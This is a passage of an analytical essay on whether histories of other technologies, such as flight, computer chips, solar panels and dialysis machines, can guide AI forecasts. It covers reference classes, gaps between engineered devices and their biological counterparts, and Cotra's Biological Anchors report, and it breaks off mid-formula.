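# Whether the history of other technologies is a valid guide to forecasting AI progress

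## What it takes to forecast AI from other technologies

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on the history of other technologies. The forecaster finds a regular pattern in how computer chips, solar panels or steam engines improved, assumes that AI will follow a similar one, and uses it to predict a date or a rate of progress. Economists use this method to forecast AI's effect on jobs and output, as do researchers trying to judge whether a dangerous system could arrive with little warning. The method is appealing because most of these forecasts concern machines that nobody has built yet, so older technologies provide the closest available evidence. Its reliability depends on how similar the older technologies were to one another and whether AI resembles them in the relevant respect.

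People cite the history of powered flight for opposite conclusions. In a 1908 speech, reproduced in the online collection *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Orville recalled that people generally thought flight was impossible, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. This story is a favourite of people who expect AI to arrive suddenly, because even the inventor did not expect flight so soon.

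But the history of flight also includes the flying car, which enthusiasts have promised for decades. On 1 January 2026, Reuters expected commercial air taxis in the UAE and China within the year (*Flying taxis set for 2026 takeoff as UAE and China lead the race*, 2026). By November, Dubai was aiming for the first half of 2027, with two aircraft flying between the Marina and the airport (Christou, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, 2026). China got further. By July, operators in two cities were selling sightseeing trips in pilotless two-seaters (Moran, *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, 2026), though nobody could yet commute in one. Both stories are accurate, and a forecaster can't tell from the history of flight which of them AI will repeat.

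### The form of the inference

The argument is that technologies A, B and C showed pattern P, AI is a technology of the same kind, and so AI will show P too. The reference class is the set of past cases with which the forecaster groups AI. The pattern is usually a regularity, such as a steady yearly fall in cost. It always concerns a metric, which is the quantity the forecaster uses to measure progress (such as energy per task or cost per unit).

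Korzekwa (2022) looked back at flight, the telegraph, nuclear weapons, the laser, penicillin and the transistor in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasting. He noticed that first versions had almost no practical value but that rapid improvement followed, and he sketched how AI would develop if it followed the same patterns. He said he had not checked the patterns rigorously and thought AI was unlikely to follow them, but he wanted a default against which to notice the differences. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) takes a more statistical approach. It reports that rates of progress have a good deal in common across a wide range of technologies and that a simple exponential curve often fits them, but it notes that finding the right metric is not always easy.

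Forecasters can use past patterns to answer four separate questions about AI: how fast it will improve, whether it will improve in many small steps or a few big jumps, where improvement will stop, and how much the result will differ from nature's design, as an aircraft differs from a bird. Airspeed records, which climbed for decades and then stopped, are the usual cautionary example of a limit. The four questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one settles little about the others. For example, a technology that improves sixfold in a single leap every ten years has about the same average rate as one that improves 20 per cent every year, so a table of average rates cannot show whether AI will give any warning.

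### Past cases or a model of the mechanism

Forecasters call reasoning from a reference class of similar cases the outside view, and reasoning from a model of how something works the inside view. For example, a team that has to write a school curriculum can list the chapters and estimate its own pace (the inside view), or ask how long earlier teams took (the outside view). The best reason for asking about earlier teams is that their results reflect everything that went wrong, including problems the new team wouldn't think to plan for.

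A further reason in AI is that forecasting models have almost no track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts on which to calibrate its methods. *Model Combination and Adjustment* discusses a related point by the economist Robin Hanson. He argues that because there are endless ways to divide up the world, a concept should prove its worth on matters close at hand before anyone applies it to the distant future. That favours patterns with a long record over ideas invented for AI alone.

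The best reason to use a model is that past cases may contain no trace of a new cause. A commenter on the copy of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that, early in the twentieth century, the atomic masses of uranium and its fission products would have helped someone predict how much nuclear weapons would matter, since the fuel holds about a million times as much energy per unit of mass as a chemical explosive. Nobody could have predicted this from a chart of improvements in conventional explosives. The example is strong, but it slightly overstates the value of a model. The masses would have revealed the size of the effect only to someone who had already thought of fission, and they could not have been used to predict when nuclear weapons would arrive.

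Forecasters usually model AI progress in terms of training computation, the total arithmetic used to train an AI system. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until it does well on a large body of data. Training computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer uses four times as much computation, and better methods make each unit go three times as far, effective compute rises twelvefold. Many of the forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

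Erdil (2025) works through such a forecast in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. He assumes the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so learning up to that age takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had passed that figure about two years before he wrote. Developers therefore have enough computation. They also have enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

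Erdil estimates when developers will find an algorithm as good as the brain's by putting bounds on the search. Thermodynamic limits mean that evolution cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find the brain's algorithm, and developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. He assumes that they are equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude (factor of ten) between those totals and the ceiling. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cross three of the fifteen orders of magnitude that remain above 10³⁰, which gives them around a 20 per cent chance of success. He halves this for doubts about the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly above 10 per cent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

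That estimate doesn't use the history of other technologies, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how closely AI resembles them. It relies instead on a guess about search, the assumption of equal likelihood. Erdil offers this assumption as a conservative way of handling ignorance and has no measurements to support it.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does passably, but that a model built from first principles is much better for tasks AI cannot do at all. He cites cases where extrapolation failed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued in an influential economics paper that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write out a procedure for every contingency, and within a decade deep learning had proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, has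 no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. These forecasters extrapolated from AI's own past rather than from other technologies, but they also assumed that the future would resemble the past. Erdil does not count the forecasts from first principles that failed, so his cases show that extrapolation can go badly wrong, but not how often the alternative does.

### A dispute about history

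People's choice of method seems to vary with their profession. According to Robusto (2025) in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, most economists use historical patterns to project manageable changes in the labour market, while leading AI developers expect systems that could outperform people at virtually all tasks, perhaps as soon as 2027.

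*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform society disagree mostly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the machines. AGI here means AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. The paper divides the debate into "transformationalists" and skeptics. Strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable, and weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-run forecasts but dispute the rate or shape of progress, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. Fisher and Severini write that everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what span of time a prediction makes sense, and whether technology as a whole grows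 exponentially, steadily or hardly at all. They hold that none of these positions can be proven scientifically.

The oldest example Fisher and Severini give is the American historian Henry Adams, who at the start of the twentieth century derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A more recent example is the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in technology as a whole, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which starts out looking exponential and then levels off. Kurzweil has replied that they differ only over how long the levelling will take. Modis's method has also failed at times. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72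 per cent, but Fisher and Severini report that adoption in the United States is now near 92 per cent and still rising.

Fisher and Severini are persuasive on the main point. While a curve is still climbing, the data often fit either shape, and skill in building AI systems doesn't give anyone special authority on how technologies behave over a century. They also argue that the transformationalist carries the heavier burden because he must defend a position on all three matters at once. Perhaps so, but a skeptic who says that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies is also making a historical claim and owes evidence for it. Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the whole matter as one that facts can't settle. A number was enough to show that Modis's ceiling was wrong, and Adams's date has passed. Whether growth in general is exponential over the whole of history may be a philosophical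 question, but we can measure how a stated metric moved in a stated set of technologies over a stated period.

### Choosing the class after the fact

The forecaster needs to state the technology, period and metric, because someone free to choose them can support any conclusion. The LessWrong commenter who brought up atomic masses made this objection to Korzekwa. Experts look foolish if the example is the Wright brothers, but enthusiasts do if it is the flying car. The steam engine's rate of progress depends on whether its history starts with Thomas Newcomen in the eighteenth century or with the steam-powered devices of antiquity. The first atomic bombs increased energy density about a millionfold but were roughly comparable to conventional bombs in explosive yield per dollar. No event could contradict the claim that every innovation smoothly continued some earlier trend, on some metric and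 over some period. The commenter remarked that even if an AI rewrote itself into something far beyond human ability in a very short time, a later blogger could draw a curve through the intermediate versions and call the change gradual.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has similarly complained that everyone who takes the outside view seems to arrive with a different reference class and a different answer. *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". One paper, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), uses three reference classes. It compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its continuity with what came before.

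In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman advises looking at the statistics of more than one reference class. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right; if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". A practised forecaster gives similar advice about AI timelines in *Multitudinous outside views*, adding that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least another dozen classes. Using several classes is sensible, but it does not help much if whoever chose them knew which answer each would give.

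The cherry-picking objection identifies a flaw in procedure, which doesn't justify the commenter's proposal to learn nothing from history. Researchers can prevent cherry-picking by choosing the technologies, dates and metric before they look at the results.

### Three tests

One test is whether the pattern is uniform across past cases. If sixty technologies all improved at nearly the same rate, a forecaster can expect a similar rate from the sixty-first, but if their rates ranged from 1 to 50 per cent a year, the average is little help and the forecast has to be as wide as that range. Korzekwa found exceptions to his patterns. One pattern is that the first version of a technology is useless, but the first nuclear weapon worked. Another is that progress speeds up after a major change in the underlying technology, but computer hardware kept improving smoothly through such changes.

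It also matters whether researchers chose the cases without regard to how they turned out. Korzekwa had drawn many of his from an earlier AI Impacts search for sudden jumps, and a reader objected that computers, guns and mobile phones might support a different conclusion. He said the objection was basically right, but noted that penicillin and the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, had turned out not to be jumps by the project's definition. A less obvious form of the same bias affects cost data, because people keep long price records for products that sold but usually have none for technologies that never left the laboratory.

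The hardest test is whether AI shares the feature that produced the pattern, because often nobody knows what that feature was. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held for decades through several changes of chip technology, yet *The Outside View isn't magic* points out that it has no clear cause. One proposal is that the law held because chip companies used it as a guide. If so, it carries over to AI only if AI developers use their trend lines in a similar way. Progress in most fields has been gradual, perhaps because human researchers, limited in number and working hours, had to make every improvement themselves. If that is the reason, progress in AI should also be gradual while people do the research, but this reason to expect it would no longer apply once AI systems did most of the work.

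## Comparing engineered devices with their biological counterparts

AI researchers are trying to build something that evolution has already produced, as other engineers did when they made pumps that do the work of hearts, panels that collect sunlight as leaves do, and cameras that detect light as eyes do. The engineering gap is the number of orders of magnitude by which a human-made device is worse (or better) than its biological counterpart on a given metric. For example, a machine that uses 1,000 times as much energy as an organ to do the same job has a gap of three. If human-made devices always fell short by about the same amount, a forecaster could take the brain's performance, adjust for the usual gap, and estimate how much computing power an artificial mind will need.

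The idea of a roughly constant gap rests largely on one eight-page working document. Its author estimates that human devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts to reach a given level of performance. Manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He describes the gap as "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent" compared with his first estimates.

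The document is unsigned and undated. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, probably wrote it, though the evidence is second-hand. An index to the blog Astral Codex Ten has an entry headed *Paul* that mentions "Paul's table" of how effectively nature outperforms humans. Cotra (2020) uses the gap between nature and human technology to forecast transformative AI in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, and says the report emerged from discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei. The author probably wrote the document in late 2018 or soon after, since its latest dated link is to an article from August 2018 and he wonders how far cameras have come in the 15 years since a 2003 model.

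### The nine comparisons

The document covers seven kinds of device and compares two of them on two metrics each. The gaps below are in orders of magnitude. Several rows of the author's summary table differ from the calculations in his text. The payback period is the time a device takes to collect or store as much energy as was used to build it.

| Device | Metric | Gap in his summary | Gap in his text |
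|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy cost | 3 worse | 2 to 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy cost | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better | slightly better |
| Solar panel | Payback period | 4 worse | about 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse | about 3 worse |
| V100 chip | Computation per watt | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| V100 chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse | about 5 worse |
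| Photodetector | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 worse | about 3 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy cost | 2 worse | no estimate |

The simplest case is the dialysis machine, which draws 2 to 3 kilowatts. A patient needs about ten hours a week on it, so it runs some 6 per cent of the time and averages roughly 170 watts. The whole human body uses about 80 watts. The author didn't know how much of that goes to the kidneys, but they make up about 0.5 per cent of body mass, so he guessed 0.5 watts. The machine therefore uses about 340 times as much power as the kidneys, a gap of about two and a half orders of magnitude. The guess depends on kidney tissue using energy at about the average rate for the body. If it used energy ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to about one and a half orders of magnitude.

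The other worked example is the V100, an Nvidia chip for training neural networks. It performs about 50 trillion FLOP per second on 300 watts. The author puts the brain at perhaps 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, the same brain figure that Erdil later used. On these figures, the brain is 300 times as efficient per watt. He then reduces the gap for three reasons. First, the chip devotes more of its resources to moving data than a brain simulation would need, and a better-matched design might gain almost a factor of ten. Second, the chip works at 16-bit precision where 8 bits would probably do, which is worth a factor of four. Third, 1,000 trillion is at the top of his range for the brain, which goes down to 100 trillion. He settles on a total reduction of about one order of magnitude, which leaves a gap of one to two orders. Applied in full, the three corrections would multiply to about 400 and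 eliminate the gap, so his estimate depends heavily on how far he applies them.

Construction costs are harder to compare because a kidney has no price, so the author converted everything into energy. For a body part, he used the energy content of its fats and proteins, about one kilocalorie per gram, and estimated that synthesising them adds perhaps 15 to 30 per cent. For a machine, he divided the price by $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Energy is usually less than half of a manufacturer's spending, so this method also counts wages, patents and profit as energy. He thought this might bias the comparison in evolution's favour by up to an order of magnitude.

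A dialysis machine costs about $1,000 for each patient it can support, which this method converts to 20,000 kilowatt-hours, while a kidney takes about 0.2 kilowatt-hours to build. He reduced this gap from five orders of magnitude to four because he had little faith in the dialysis industry's efficiency. The energy equivalent of a phone camera is six orders of magnitude higher than that of an eye, after adjusting for the camera's fewer pixels. Matching the brain's raw computation would take twenty V100s, at an assumed cost of $60,000, and their energy equivalent is about 600,000 times what it takes to build a brain. He thought this gap was also overstated by an order of magnitude.

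He tested his manufacturing estimates against plants, and they matched poorly. His figure for the energy in a leaf implied that a leaf recovers that energy in about a minute, yet the fastest-growing water plants take around half a day to double. Part of the discrepancy comes from an error. He gives rice leaves a mass of 20 to 50 grams per square metre, then uses 40 grams for ten square metres. Correcting this would remove about one of the nearly three orders of magnitude of discrepancy. He did not notice the error, but he concluded that he had little confidence in his estimates of manufacturing costs.

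### How uniform the gap is

The document gives no average or measure of spread, but both can be calculated from its figures. The nine gaps have a mean of about 2.3 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of about 1.6, using the midpoint of each range in the summary. With the figures from the text instead, and solar efficiency counted as a tie, the mean is about 2.6 and the standard deviation is the same. One standard deviation either side of the first mean runs from about 5 times worse than nature to about 7,000 times worse. This is a wide range for a forecaster. The author suggests that computing improves by about one order of magnitude every five years, and at that rate the two ends are 16 years apart.

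Across the nine rows, human devices are usually worse than their biological counterparts, and they are better only in solar efficiency. This pattern may have more to do with the metrics than with engineering in general. Animals have to find their own food, so evolution favoured saving energy, whereas engineers with mains power often have more important things to optimise. Aircraft would have beaten birds in a comparison of top speeds.

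The rows also mix two kinds of quantity. Six concern the resources needed to run a device and average 1.75 orders of magnitude, while the three that concern the resources needed to build one average 3.3. The solar panel is in both groups. It is one order better than a leaf at converting light but four orders worse at repaying the resources used to build it, a difference of five orders for the same device. Applying the typical gap to AI would first require knowing which kind of quantity training computation resembles, and the document doesn't settle that.

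Some of the entries are shaky. In the energy-storage row, the author estimates that an industrial plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas has to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it. He guesses that a liver, converting sugar to fat, would need about 12 hours. The ratio is nearly 1,700, or about three orders of magnitude, but the summary lists two. For locomotion, the text has no calculation, only a list of things he would like to look at. One of them is a comparison between a 20-kilogram industrial robot arm that lifts 5 kilograms and a 4-kilogram human arm that lifts 20.

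The photodetector row shows how much judgement can go into one number. The author started from a published comparison of digital cameras with the human eye and picked the most balanced camera, the 2003 model. It used about ten times the power of the eye, with a tenth of the resolution in time and a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying these shortfalls gives a gap of four to five orders of magnitude. He thought this was unfair to the camera, because the comparison uses the eye's best performance on every measure at once. For instance, it uses the eye's sharpness at the centre of the visual field, although most of the field is much blurrier. He lowered the gap to three or four orders for that camera and guessed about three for photodetectors in general. The correction for the camera seems fair, but at one order of magnitude it is as large as the difference between the two ends of the range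 he calls typical, which is two to three orders.

The table omits some organs because engineers have barely tried to replace them. The author argued that a device 100 times less efficient than the organ would often be useless as an implant, so nobody invests in one. Artificial hearts are included because their efficiency penalty was tolerable. Physiologists haven't described many of the liver's functions well enough for anyone to copy them, and the author worried that this would tend to be true of the hardest things biology does. Both kinds of omission make engineering look better than it is. He recognised that the sample was unrepresentative and wanted to know how often the gap exceeds three orders of magnitude, but nobody can estimate that from a list of devices that already work.

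### Gaps that close at different speeds

A more basic difficulty is that the gap changes over time, as the document's short notes on history show. In 2000, a cheap processor delivered about 500 million FLOP per second on 20 watts. The V100 does several thousand times better per watt, but the document puts the real improvement at about three orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten every five years or so. If the V100 was one to two orders behind the brain around 2018, computers were four to five behind in 2000. At that rate, a gap of one and a half orders in 2018 would have closed by about 2026.

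Other devices improved more slowly. Solar panels cost about 100 times more when they became practical in the 1960s than when he wrote, half a century later. Among the cameras in the comparison with the eye, none made between 2003 and 2008 decisively beat the 2003 model. Digital cameras have become much better value, however. A one-megapixel model cost $10,000 in 1991, which he estimates was about four orders of magnitude worse value than later ones.

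Gaps that close at different speeds cannot stay equal. If computing, solar power and photodetectors were all roughly two or three orders of magnitude behind nature in 2018, their gaps must have differed much more in 1990 and will diverge again. The similarity in 2018 would then be a coincidence of timing, and would not help forecasters who want to know about later decades.

### What would make the claim credible

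Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, both defended this style of reasoning and listed what it lacks in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The post accused the charitable funder Open Philanthropy of relying on bad forecasts of when AI would arrive. Shah considered forecasts anchored to biology and computation a bad way to predict timelines, but better than all the others. He said people had tried the reasoning on a few cases with known answers and "it seems like it kinda sorta works". This was his reply to the objection that nature's figures should be no guide to human inventions, because people build things by completely different means.

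He also conceded that the argument was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". He was bothered by the claim that the gap is about the same in every field at a given time. Dialysis machines and microchips have almost nothing in common mechanically, so it would be odd for both to trail nature by the same factor. He found the support for this claim very small and fragile.

Shah would find the comparison much more convincing if somebody fixed the metrics in advance. The document explains the choice of metrics, but he did not think he could repeat the exercise as originally intended. He also asked how the comparison carries over to AI. A forecaster can match the size of the brain to the size of a neural network, or the computation a brain performs while learning to the computation used in training, and it's not obvious why one match is better than the other. Both points concern the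 choice of metric, which changes the gap between the solar panel and its biological counterpart by five orders of magnitude.

More cases and more careful estimates would help too. Shah was uneasy about the many rough steps in the document that its author defends as unlikely to be off by an order of magnitude. Each defense may be reasonable, but the claim being tested is that the gaps agree to within about an order of magnitude, so errors of that size matter.

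Shah's most useful test is to repeat the analysis for 2000 or 1950 and see whether the devices of that time also shared a common gap. He pointed out that this amounts to checking whether the chosen metrics improved at similar rates in different fields. The document's notes suggest that they didn't, since computing gained an order of magnitude every five years and solar power took about 25. This first evidence is unfavourable, but the notes are rough and cover only a few devices, so they don't settle the question. Shah also wanted a theory of why the gap should be constant, and he sketched one.

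Another participant asked why anyone should change their beliefs much because of a crazy argument, even if it was the best one available. He thought a detailed but unlikely model was mostly useful for prompting better ideas. Shah replied that he had used the word "crazy" loosely. He gave the approach a medium probability of being a generally good framework, and he thought it should change people's beliefs more than any other argument he knew, including a gut sense of how near AGI is. Yudkowsky's answer to such forecasts was that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. Shah's position is defensible for somebody who has to decide how to spend money and has nothing better to go on. But it only justifies giving the gap some weight among other rough evidence, not treating two to three orders of magnitude as a measured constant.

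### Flight, measured in detail

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a project close to what Shah asked for. It lists 32 problems that have both evolved and engineered solutions, from swimming and jumping to adhesion, toxicity and the detection of sound. For each, the researchers planned to collect the best natural and engineered solutions, with performance over time where available. They wanted to know how long engineers take to go from half of nature's performance to matching it and then doubling it, and how performance changes over time around the point where they match it. They also planned to ask how efficient the first machines to match nature were, how soon more efficient ones followed, and how closely the designs resembled nature's. The more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly they would expect AI to fit the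 same pattern.

This would be a proper test of uniformity, but the group's plan still describes the project as having no results, and AI Impacts has published comparisons for only one of the 32 problems, flight.

AI Impacts first published the flight study in December 2020 as *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* It compared two animals, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross, with nine machines, including the Wright Flyer, the Boeing 747-400, a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel, and a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The study measured efficiency in two ways, as distance travelled per unit of energy and as that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, which gives a heavy aircraft credit for carrying its own weight.

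| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Transatlantic model aeroplane | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

These are middle estimates, except for the Zephyr, which has only one estimate. In the 2020 version, animals outperformed machines on both metrics, but by very different margins. With mass included, the albatross was 2 to 8 times better than the 747. On distance alone, the butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times better than the best machine, the model aeroplane. The engineering gap for flight was therefore either less than one order of magnitude or around four, depending only on whether the metric included mass. Ignoring mass strongly favours very light flyers such as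 the butterfly, which weighs about half a gram.

*Flights of wonder*, which announced the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won". It also reports that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting the energy it gets from the wind. It also describes how researchers in 1979 estimated butterflies' performance in the air by weighting dead ones with plasticine, throwing them across a room and measuring the flights that looked stable.

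AI Impacts (2020) revised the study in October 2022 by adding the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered plane that weighs 75 kilograms. On the metric that includes mass, the Zephyr beat the albatross by a factor of about 50, reversing the earlier result. On distance alone, the butterfly still led, but its lead fell to a factor of about 200.

The sudden jump comes from how the Zephyr's score was calculated. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres the plane flew over 26 days by the energy in one full charge of its batteries, but the plane recharged from the sun as it flew. If it used one full charge a day, its score with mass included would drop from 111.7 to about 4.3, only about twice the albatross's. On distance alone, the butterfly's lead would again be a factor of thousands. Counting the solar energy that went straight to the motors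 would lower the plane's score further.

The researchers applied their rule consistently, since they also didn't count the energy that the albatross and the butterfly drew from moving air. Under that rule, though, the metric largely measures how well a flyer collects energy from its surroundings, and the score of a solar plane that never landed would grow without limit. This does not seem a sound basis for saying engineers have beaten evolution by two orders of magnitude. More importantly for forecasting, a comparison that reverses when one aircraft is added is not very reliable.

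AI Impacts called its results weak evidence. The researchers had chosen the flyers informally, some "for reasons that are now obscure". Nobody had designed any of the machines purely to score well on these metrics, and the albatross also has to lay eggs and catch fish as well as fly.

The table allows a small version of Shah's historical test. When efficiency takes mass into account, the Wright Flyer was about 50 times worse than the albatross but could still fly, while the 747 is less than 4 times worse. The gap in flight therefore shrank more than tenfold over the twentieth century, far more slowly than the gap in computing.

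### Birds, brains and engines

That last fact is central to Daniel Kokotajlo's argument in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which draws a different lesson from biology. He claims that a brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence of how hard AI will be to build. He objects to the common reasoning that transformative AI must be far off because the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give a machine and that evolution took ages to produce.

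He replies that evolution makes things complicated and efficient whether or not a simpler design would work. Suppose a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI. Evolution would still not have produced a brain that large, because it would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. Nor would evolution have produced a design that needed ten times the experience, since an animal with a childhood that long would probably die before it finished. Over millions of generations, it developed clever shortcuts instead. The brain would therefore look just as it does now even if the simple design would work, so its intricacy isn't evidence either way.

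Kokotajlo imagines a debate in the late nineteenth century. An optimist says that people will build a flying machine within a few years of having engines with as much power for their weight as bird muscle. A skeptic answers that birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, that nobody understands how, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce these abilities. In the modern version, the threshold is the computation needed to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, which Kokotajlo calls the human-brain-human-lifetime milestone.

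Kokotajlo guessed, before he had any data, that power-to-weight ratio had been the critical variable for powered flight. A research assistant then collected figures for engines, mostly from before 1910, and plotted them against bird muscle. Engines improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time they caught up with muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that the Wright brothers' experiments determined who invented it.

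The graph is less decisive than he suggests. Inventors were learning about wings and control while engines were getting lighter, so a single date can't show whether flight was held back by lack of knowledge or by heavy engines. He also knew when the Wrights flew, which makes it easier to pick the right variable. Still, his first step doesn't depend on the graph. Aircraft flew without flapping, soaring, or anything like a bird's efficiency, and much of what looked essential to bird flight turned out to be unnecessary.

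To show that powerful enough engines would make flight easy even for clumsy designers, Kokotajlo described a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity for stability. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft, which is slightly awkward for his argument that the remaining details are usually manageable. He conceded the mistake but stood by the general point.

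Kokotajlo thinks an argument from the brain can still succeed if it shows that AI needs the property in question and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. His example is learning from little data, which people do much better than AI systems. That difference alone proves little, since aeroplanes work well despite using energy so wastefully that a bird doing the same would starve. A better argument would be that running a company or designing a chip involves situations with too few examples for a slow learner, that decades of effort have failed to produce a fast one, and that larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't persuaded, partly because he had made up its factual claims for illustration. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need a bird's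 energy efficiency.

One reader thought that EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learned from far less experience than its predecessors, had quickly refuted the claim that fast learning was decades away. That may be true of games, but in 2025 Erdil still thought the main thing developers lacked was a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, so the better version of the argument is unresolved.

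Another reader asked whether nuclear fusion would support the opposite conclusion. Nature's only working fusion reactors are stars. An optimist could have correctly identified temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas as the important variables, but badly underestimated how long the details would take by assuming that the rest only required stronger magnets. Flight and fusion together suggest that a forecast needs to identify the critical variable and estimate how much work remains once engineers have enough of it. Two cases with opposite outcomes give no typical figure for that work. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence and wanted a wider study of attempts to copy biology. He thought that if flight proved typical, that would be strong evidence that transformative AI is close.

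Another objection is that intelligence may be harder to achieve than flight. Evolution produced flight at least four separate times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence only once. This is a reasonable ground for caution, though not a strong one. High intelligence might be rare because it is difficult to build, or because a large brain seldom helps an animal enough to make up for the food it requires. The second reason would not hold back AI companies, which can draw on far more energy than an animal can.

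Kokotajlo's parallel also yields a prediction, since his optimist expects human-level AI within a few years of the milestone. By Erdil's estimate of the brain's computing power, the largest training runs passed the computation of a human lifetime in about 2023. But people can disagree about whether developers have reached the milestone, because Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined and said that it might be further off than it seemed.

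## Forecasts of AI built from other technologies, and how they have fared

The best-known forecast to draw on the engineering gap is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a walk-through of the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. It is too early to grade those dates, but researchers have since measured several of the numbers behind them, including one that Cotra had to borrow from other problems.

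### From a brain to a date

Cotra started from the amount of computation the brain performs. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating it. The simplest assumes that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying about one signal per second, and that each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP. This gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure Erdil later used. In *New report on how much computational power it takes*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith judges that this is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at under 10 per cent.

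Cotra then multiplied her estimate by ten, because she expected AI systems to use computation less efficiently than a brain. She drew on comparisons between engineered devices and their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, and between AI systems and animals with similar computing power. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee, and Cotra thought it was about as impressive, though Alexander said he had no idea what this meant.

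The next step was to convert the computation needed to run such a system into the computation needed to train it, which is far larger. Cotra first estimated the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. She assumed that the network would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. This led her to about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had about 10¹¹. Her formula for training was:

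Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

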